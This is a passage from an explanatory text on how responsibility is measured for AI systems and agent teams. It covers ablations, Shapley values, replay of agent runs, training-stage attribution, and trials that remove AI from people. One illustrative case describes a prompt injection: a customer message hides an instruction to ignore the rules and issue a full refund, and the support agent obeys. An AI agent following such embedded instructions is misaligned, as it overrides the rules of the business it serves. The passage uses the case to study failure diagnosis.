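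Mu and Najib avoid choosing between causal models. They calculate each car's share of responsibility at the snowy junction from the chances of a crash under different strategies, and trials can measure those chances. They also show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey. But under their strict reference state, half of the clinician's share in the sepsis case would come from a comparison with an AI that responds perfectly, instead of the actual one. And because the shares depend only on strategies, two clinicians with identical habits and identical AI systems would be equally responsible, even if one patient lived and the other died.

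## Removing parts of an AI system and running it again

To find out what one part of an AI system contributes, a developer can often remove that part, run the system again on the same task and compare the results. The second run is the counterfactual, and anyone can inspect it, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. The developer still has to choose what to put in the part's place and make sure that nothing else differs between the two runs.

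### Four ways to take an agent out of a team

Many AI systems are now teams of agents, each a language model with its own role, instructions and tools. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four interventions for measuring what each agent contributes:

- Deletion: the team runs without the agent.
- Imagined deletion: another language model, acting as a judge, predicts how the team would do without the agent, and nobody reruns anything.
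- Replacement: the agent keeps its role, instructions and tools but runs on a different model.
- Improved prompt: the agent keeps its model but gets better instructions, which an automatic optimizer writes.

Each intervention gives the agent a different reference state. Let $v_b(S)$ be the team's average score when the agents in group *S* switch to their reference states *b* and the others stay as they are. The leave-one-out effect of intervening on agent *i* is then

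$$v_b(\{i\}) - v_b(\varnothing),$$

which is negative if the team does worse after the intervention. Lu and colleagues also calculated Shapley values.

The experiments used four sets of tasks. PlanCraft involves crafting objects in a version of Minecraft, and WorkBench covers office work such as scheduling and email. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions about a fixed collection of 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five workers, all running on GPT-5.4. In independent teams the workers never communicated, and in decentralized teams they shared their findings. Centralized teams had a coordinator that handed out subtasks and wrote the final answer. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, and their workers could also talk to one another.

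In every team with a coordinator, deleting the coordinator did more harm than deleting any other agent, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing the coordinator's model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03, so the teams needed a coordinator, but the choice between the two models made little difference.

To measure how concentrated the effects were, Lu and colleagues used normalized entropy,

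$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *n* is the number of agents and $p_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the total effect, ignoring signs. It is 0 if one agent accounts for everything and 1 if all agents matter equally. These are the results for PlanCraft:

| Intervention | Centralized team | Hybrid team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined deletion | 0.422 | 0.424 |
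| Replacement | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Improved prompt | 0.811 | 0.728 |

Replacement spreads importance more widely here because it leaves the coordinator's job in place. In teams without a coordinator, deletion can spread it more widely instead. In decentralized PlanCraft teams, the entropy was 0.713 for deletion and 0.469 for replacement.

The result of replacing an agent also depends on the substitute model. In a further test on PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as deleting the agent.

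A developer should therefore measure the change they are considering. On LiveCodeBench, only the coder agent can edit the program. In teams without a coordinator, deleting the coder had a Shapley value of about −0.63, but giving it a better prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03. On WorkBench, improving one agent's prompt raised success by 11 percentage points when the researchers chose the agent by testing new prompts, and by 4 points when they chose it by deleting agents.

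A part's measured effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Lu and colleagues replaced the models in a medical team of agents one at a time. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the team's ethics score by 0.08 and its diagnostic accuracy by 0.01. Replacing the specialist's model also lowered accuracy slightly, but it raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the models of three agents that seemed to hurt the ethics score raised it by 4 points without reducing accuracy, whereas deleting three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. The agents' roles were therefore useful, even though the models filling them were poorly suited to ethics questions.

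### Asking a judge instead of rerunning

Running every possible group of agents on PlanCraft cost about $264 for each team structure, while asking a language model judge to predict the results for the same groups cost about $7. But the judge's predictions were wrong in 30–52% of PlanCraft cases, usually because it predicted success and the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated success more. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric or revise its answer didn't solve the problem.

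The judges did better at ranking groups than at predicting their scores. For centralized PlanCraft teams, the correlation between the judges' rankings and those from real deletion was 0.67 to 0.80, close to the 0.76 to 0.86 that Lu and colleagues found between repeated rounds of real deletion. For hybrid teams, it was near zero. A judge might therefore help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer would still need to run the tests.

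It costs even less to change one agent at a time. This used between about a half and a twelfth as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as calculating Shapley values, and usually ranked the agents similarly. It works badly when agents duplicate each other. On WorkBench, where two agents had the same role, the correlation with the Shapley ranking fell as low as 0.10 when agents were deleted. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent an identical clone, so removing any single agent has no effect on the outcome, as with the clinic's copies of one AI.

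### When the team cannot run without the agent

Some agents can't be deleted without stopping the whole team. Suppose the clinic uses a small program to send scans to the doctor and the AI. Without it, nobody reads any scans, and the chance of catching a tumour falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The program's leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.80, as much as the two readers together contribute. But any other program that forwards files would do just as well.

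When a team can't run, a common workaround is to score it zero and continue the calculation. Lu and colleagues warn that this mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. An engineer worried about breakdowns may care about both, but the second is a misleading measure of how well the agent does its work.

Ben-Gal and Tong describe a removal rule and an alternative, retention, that keeps every agent in the system. Under removal, the analyst deletes some agents, holds the outputs of the others fixed and runs what is left. Under retention, the analyst holds some agents' outputs fixed, lets the remaining agents produce new outputs in their usual way, and averages over the results. Retention works even for a chain of agents that would break if one were missing, because every agent still produces an output.

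The two rules can give very different answers. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, two agents each answer a question, and a router uses the first agent's answer with probability 0.8 and the second's with probability 0.2. A right answer earns 1. Suppose also that the first agent is right half the time on such questions, and that the router's probabilities stay the same whatever the answers are. The first agent's contribution is then:

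| Who is right this time | Expected score | Contribution under removal | Contribution under retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only the first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Removal compares the first agent's answer with the second agent's, because without the first agent the router would always have to use the second's answer. Retention compares the first agent's answer with the answers that agent usually gives. If both agents are right, for instance, replacing the first agent's answer with a fresh one from the same agent would give an expected score of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, 0.4 less than the actual score.

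Ben-Gal and Tong prove that contributions under retention are always valid signals for training. But an agent that always gives the right answer would get no credit when the other outputs stay fixed, because its usual answer is just as good as the one it gave. A company deciding whether to keep paying for that agent should measure its contribution by removal or replacement instead.

### Rerunning from a single step

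The same approach can show where one agent went wrong. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a method called C3 holds constant everything that happened before a decision, samples other messages or actions from one agent, and measures how well the team then performs. Shah's Causal Agent Replay does something similar for the steps of a single agent.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The mistake was the decision to give the refund, one step before the agent sent the money.

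To test a step, Causal Agent Replay keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Because language models choose partly at random, the program repeats this many times and calculates how often the run still ends badly. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step onwards.

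Choosing a step again also means redoing every later step, which makes harmless early steps appear to cause the failure. Suppose a run has three steps, and only the second affects the outcome. That step goes wrong 70% of the time, and it went wrong in this run. Rerunning from the second step reduces the failure rate from 100% to 70%. Rerunning from the first step does the same, because it also redoes the second. Rerunning from the third changes nothing. Shah's rule is to attribute the failure to the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the second.

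This rule is misleading when a failure needs two mistakes, because it picks only the later one. Shah uses Shapley values for such cases. In a synthetic test with two jointly responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The first two should have been equal, and their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91.

Rerunning a step can also miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always obeys the hidden instruction, rerunning any step leads to another refund, so no step appears to matter. The developer would have to delete the instruction from the message to see its effect. Shah tested the method only on synthetic models where the correct answer was known. The demonstrations used imitation tools, but a developer can't repeat an actual refund hundreds of times.

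### Checking that the second run matches the first

All these methods assume that the developer can restore the system exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how this can fail without anyone noticing. They saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and restored them. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions, but the tools failed at random. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

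The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Each restored copy started the sequence again from the beginning. Five copies of the same snapshot therefore agreed with one another in all 24 cases, and a developer who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original run as well.

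Restoring that position serves the same purpose as abduction. An analyst studying patients has to infer the chance factors in the actual case from its outcome, but an analyst studying software can sometimes save them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run, such as the original, when a fixed test policy chooses the actions. To find out what would have happened in one particular run, the restored run has to match exactly when nothing is changed. To estimate an average effect, restored and original runs only need to have the same spread of results, within a margin set in advance. None of the methods they reviewed reported a certificate. Causal Agent Replay includes a measure of how often replayed actions match the original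 ones, but Shah gives no figure for it.

The mismatches never changed the final grade in the test because the script retried each failed tool until it worked, so comparing final grades would not have revealed the problem. The experiment shows that a snapshot can leave out something important for exact replay, but not that the omission would change a real agent's behaviour.

How faithful a replay appears depends on what one compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in printed text, databases and final verdicts. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised the number to 68, but most of the extra 26 had differed only in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. If one compares only the databases and verdicts,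 the gap between the two setups is 4 runs.

Even a full match can hide a difference that appears later. In one case, two replays matched on all three checks, but their random number generators were in different states. When Liu and Lu then sent each the same password reset request, both gave the same reply but stored different data.

Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Developers who use hosted models may therefore have to settle for average effects over many reruns.

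Saving the random numbers doesn't fully settle a single case either. Once a step changes, the agent reads and writes different text, and Shah notes that random numbers are hard to match between such different conversations. So once the runs diverge, it is again unclear what counts as the same luck, a problem that also affected the sepsis result.

Editing only what an agent remembers can put it in a situation that could never have arisen. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and the developer removes the mistake from its history but doesn't restore the file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that running the agent again from there measures only the effect of what the agent sees. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the developer has to go back to before it happened or restore the file as well.

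### When experts name different causes

If rerunning is too expensive, a developer can ask experts to read the record of a failed run and find the mistake. Three experts did this independently for 289 runs in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by In, Kim and colleagues, marking every step they thought had led to the failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one expert marked. Exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

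Careful experts can blame different steps because they compare the run with different ideas of a good strategy. In one example, an analyst thinks the team should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The experts also wrote down what the agent should have done at each faulty step, which amounts to choosing a reference state.

Earlier tests of whether language models can diagnose failures accepted only one step as correct, and the models did badly. Instead, In and colleagues ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. Six language models then produced their own rankings, each based on three attempts. For the more complex teams, agreement with the experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores 0.13.

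*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids expert labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. A language model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the environment to that point, checking every recorded observation byte for byte, and let the original agent continue five times from the new action. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from the original action. If the new action leads to success in four of its five runs and the original action in one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would get credit for successes that came only from trying again.

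The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, five of which no model could repair. Testing repairs is fairer than checking whether a model agrees with one expert, because the model gets credit for any step whose correction fixes the run. But that step isn't necessarily the first mistake, since a successful repair may come well after it, as Canale and Soulis point out. If an agent misreads a policy at step 10 and could still catch the error at step 40, correcting either step might save the run. An engineer could choose whichever is easier to fix, but someone assigning blame would still have to decide between them.

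### Removing a stage of training

The cause of a failure may also lie in how a model was trained. Developers usually train a model in stages, for instance on a large general collection of text and then on examples of a particular task. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had never happened. For a stage *S* in a training run of *K* steps, the effect on example *x* is

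$$\tau_{K,S} = \gamma(x,\theta_K(1_S)) - \gamma(x,\theta_K(0_S)),$$

where $\theta_K(1_S)$ is the actual final model, $\theta_K(0_S)$ is the one that would have resulted from skipping the stage, and $\gamma$ measures performance. Retraining the model without the stage gives the answer directly, but this is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from a record of the original training.

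They start with the change that one training step made to the model's parameters and to its momentum, a running total of past updates that also affects the next one. Call this change *w*. They then calculate how each later step would have enlarged or reduced it:

$$w_{k+1} = M_k w_k.$$

The matrix $M_k$ depends on the learning rate, the momentum, the weight decay (a pull towards smaller parameters) and the curvature of the training loss at step *k*. The estimated effect of a stage is the sum over its steps,

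$$\hat\tau_{K,S} = \sum_{t\in S} \nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)^\top E_t,$$

where $E_t$ is the part of the final parameters that still comes from step *t*, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\gamma$ shows how sensitive performance is to each parameter. The values of $E_t$ don't depend on the example, so the developer can calculate them once and reuse them for any behaviour.

A model with one parameter shows why old steps are hard to trace. Suppose there is no momentum or weight decay, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2. Each later step multiplies the original change by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so after ten steps about 11% of it is left. If the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the change by 1.2, and after ten steps it is more than six times as large. Any error in the estimate can grow in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

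$$\frac{L D_S^2}{2\Lambda}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-t_1)}.$$

Here $D_S$ is the total size of the skipped changes, *L* caps how fast the curvature can vary, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, and $K-t_1$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The limit grows exponentially with $K-t_1$, so the method is most reliable for late stages.

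Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining. For small networks that recognize handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95. On larger tasks it varied more:

| Task | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

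The photographs fit the prediction that early stages are harder to trace, but the X-rays don't, since the last stage had the lowest correlation.

The estimates can also help repair a model. In the photographs, blond hair was correlated with gender, so a model trained to recognize blond hair could rely on gender. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages, found the two that most strengthened the link between the model's answers and gender, and retrained without them, which weakened the link. Skipping the stage with the most negative effect strengthened it.

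The method needs a complete record of training, and Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on small and medium-sized models. Because the method adds up the effects of individual steps, it can miss overdetermination, such as when two stages of training teach the model the same thing.

Even exact retraining assumes that the developer would have left all the other stages unchanged. A company that skipped a stage might have trained longer on something else or started from a different model. The comparison measures the stage's effect on this model, but it doesn't show which model the company would have released instead.

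## Taking AI away from people and measuring the difference

Researchers compare different people, tasks or periods because they can't restore a doctor to an earlier state, as a developer can restore software. How they set up the comparison determines which kind of AI removal they measure.

A randomized trial selects at random who works with the AI, or which tasks they may use it for. If the clinic tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to switch its AI off, the trial would measure the effect of losing it today, which is 0.30 for a doctor who is out of practice at working without it. A held-back group never receives a system that everyone else gets. A doctor in that group would still be used to working without the AI, so the difference would be 0.20. In a sudden outage, everyone in one place loses the system at once. The difference includes the same 0.30 effect, but also the effects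 of the disruption and of whatever people use instead.

### Removing a system for one user or for all

Any of these designs can mislead if one person's exposure to a system affects other people's outcomes, which statisticians call interference. The notation $Y_t(u)$ for a potential outcome can't represent interference, because it includes only the treatment that unit *u* receives.

Suppose two clinics use the AI, and each sees 100 patients with tumours. With the AI a clinic catches 90 of the tumours, and without it an out-of-practice doctor catches 60. Both clinics send their patients to the same hospital, which can treat only 160 in time and shares out its places in proportion to the number of patients each clinic sends. These are the numbers who get treatment in time:

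| Where the AI is running | First clinic's patients | Second clinic's patients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both clinics | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Second clinic only | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Neither clinic | 60 | 60 | 120 |

If the first clinic loses its AI, the hospital has room for all 90 patients from the second. A researcher who then compared the two clinics would conclude that the AI gets 30 more patients treated per clinic. But removing the AI from both clinics reduces the number treated by only 20 per clinic, because the shortage of places had already limited each to 80. Removing the AI from just one clinic also gives a poor estimate of its effect on the total, because the first removal lowers the total by 10 and the second lowers it by another 30.

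Here the comparison between clinics exaggerates the effect of removing the system for everyone. It would understate the effect if benefits spread, for instance if doctors without the AI learned from colleagues who had it. Researchers can reduce either error by switching the system off for whole groups, such as all the clinics that share a hospital, but this leaves fewer units to compare.

### Two hours without AI

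*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. Otherwise, AI could have changed what counted as a task, for instance by leading developers to split one into several.

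The trial measured the change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

and *S* came out at 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%. Merely imagining the removal gave the wrong answer here, as it often did when language models predicted how a team of agents would do without one of its members.

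The trial estimated the effect of having access to AI, because developers could choose not to use it when they thought it wouldn't help. The slowdown therefore presumably came partly from developers misjudging when AI would help. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their projects very well.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks:

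| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for ten of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds five of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to about 17%.

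The study had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more of the people who would miss AI most. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

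METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but make the work less realistic. Another option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit people willing to go without AI, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

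Some developers told METR that they now take on different kinds of work with AI agents, and better pay can't solve that problem. If nobody would attempt a task without AI, it makes little sense to ask how much time AI saves on it.

### Comparing AI with the internet

In the METR trials, Becker and colleagues let developers use search engines for every task, so the no-AI baseline was working with the tools that programmers already had.

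Safety researchers use the same kind of comparison to test whether an AI system would help people do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. One group gets the AI and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Suppose 10% of people would succeed with neither, 40% with the internet and 45% with both. The AI adds 5 percentage points. Comparing people who have both with people who have neither would give 35 points, 30 of which the internet provides on its own. A company deciding whether to release the AI should use the 5-point figure, because people will have the internet either way.

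Becker and colleagues say that research on how much AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats has had mixed results. The internet-only baseline also changes over time. Some search engines that Becker and colleagues allowed in their trial already used AI behind the scenes. As more search engines do so, people with "only the internet" get more help from AI, and the measured difference can shrink even if AI is as useful as ever. A small difference could therefore mean that the AI adds little to what people can already do, or that both groups are using AI.

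### Users who never had the ranked feed

A company can avoid taking a system away from people by never giving it to some of them. In 2016 Twitter began to use machine learning to choose and order the posts in users' feeds, but it excluded a random 1% of users. They continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured how much the ranking amplified a set of posts:

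$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{chance that a user with the ranked feed sees the posts}}{\text{chance that a held-back user sees them}} - 1.$$

In six of seven countries, the ranking amplified politicians' posts from the largest mainstream right-wing party more than those from the largest mainstream left-wing party between April and August 2020. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

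Because of interference, these figures don't show what politics would have looked like on a Twitter where nobody had the ranked feed. Nearly everyone else had it, so held-back users still saw posts that others had found through it and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the two groups more alike, so the figures probably understate the effect. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, which changed the system the experiment was measuring.

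A later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, compared switching the ranked feed on with switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and chose the feed at random. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had:

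| Political attitude | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. This could also help explain why an earlier study on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the ranked feed off. However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

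Adaptation increased the measured effect of switching off the AI at the clinic, but on X it can make the ranked feed look as if it never had an effect.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. Several economists used the block to estimate how ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If output fell by 3% in Italy and by 1% elsewhere, they would attribute a fall of 2 percentage points to the block. This assumes that without the block, output in Italy would have changed by the same percentage as output elsewhere.

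Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

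A revised version with more data replaced this result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users and found no overall change for experienced programmers, although they completed slightly fewer routine tasks. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two business days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), however, estimates that the block immediately lowered Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%.

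These studies disagree on whether the block helped or hurt, so they are weak evidence of ChatGPT's value to programmers. They show more about how people respond when they lose a system. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard.

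As *Beyond Code* points out, people who get round a block dilute its measured effect. If a share *c* of users keep their access and the rest each lose an amount *L*, the average loss is

$$(1-c)L.$$

If losing ChatGPT cuts a user's output by 10%, but 40% of users get round the block, the average loss is only 6%. But finding a way round also takes time, which can make ChatGPT look more useful than it was. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought this lost time probably explained the fall in output. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months when it was blocked, so few people can have depended on it the way developers later depended on coding agents.

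### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Several studies have tested whether doctors get worse at unaided work after they start using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and the three months after the change:

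| Period and use of AI | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection with the AI is 2.9 percentage points higher than in examinations in the same months with the AI switched off. It is 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived, although this difference is not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors who use AI for half of their patients may do worse than usual with the other half.

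The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% may have causes other than a loss of skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients and the time of year as other possible causes. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits rather than lost the skill.

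van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same main title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths might pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did stay almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 afterwards, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a decline. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues agree that their study can only suggest a hypothesis.

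Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 examinations. They found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. The six experienced doctors did no better with AI. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group did significantly worse after stopping AI than before starting it. But the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the time they worked without AI again, which could hide a loss of skill.

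The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. If they are right, a trial that switches the AI on and off from day to day would exaggerate the long-term harm of removing it, because the doctors would never have time to readjust. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth and used different AI systems, so finding out whether any decline is temporary would require a trial that tracks the same doctors while they use AI and after they stop.

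### More code, but not as many releases

The measured effect also depends on the choice of outcome, as it did with the medical team of agents. At the two clinics that share a hospital, having the AI instead of an out-of-practice doctor working alone raises the number of tumours caught from 120 to 180 (50%). The number of patients treated in time rises only from 120 to 160 (33%), because the hospital runs out of places.

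Software development has similar limits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure what happened after they adopted AI tools. They matched each of these developers with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group, because many who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own:

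| Outcome | Level with AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason is that people still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

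$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where *A* is the amount of work that arrives from the AI and *H* is the human effort available to process it. With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by only 21%, and no amount of extra AI work can raise it by more than 26% unless people also do more.

The rise in commits doesn't contradict the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues timed tasks that were fixed in advance because AI can lead developers to write more code without getting more done. Demirer and colleagues also included newer tools and less experienced developers. METR assigned AI at random, but the GitHub developers chose when to adopt it, perhaps just as they were starting a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding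 tools without AI.

They then examined whether people used the extra software. More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, with little change on a fourth site, SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. New apps also compete for the same users, which is another form of interference. A developer who releases an app with AI's help may take users from another developer, so adding up individual developers' gains would overstate AI's effect on total app use.

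## What courts compare when they test causation

A court hearing a negligence claim considers whether the harm would still have happened without the breach, which is the specific thing the defendant did wrong. It keeps the defendant and the product in the comparison. Researchers who take AI away from people, by contrast, usually measure the effect of the whole system.

In *Perkins v. Texas & New Orleans Railroad* (1962), a train hit a car at a crossing and killed a passenger in the car. The train was going 37 miles per hour, although the railway's own limit was 25. Without the train the passenger would have lived, but the railway was entitled to run trains. The Louisiana Supreme Court therefore asked whether the same train would have hit the car at 25 miles per hour. It found no proof that the train would have missed the car, so the claim failed.

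### Removing the defect and keeping the AI

When the clinic's AI reads scans alone, it misses 20 tumours in 100, ten of which a doctor in practice would have caught. Suppose all 20 scans came from an older type of scanner, and the developer had carelessly failed to test the software on such scans. A properly tested version would have spotted six of the tumours:

| | Tested version would have spotted it | Tested version would have missed it too |
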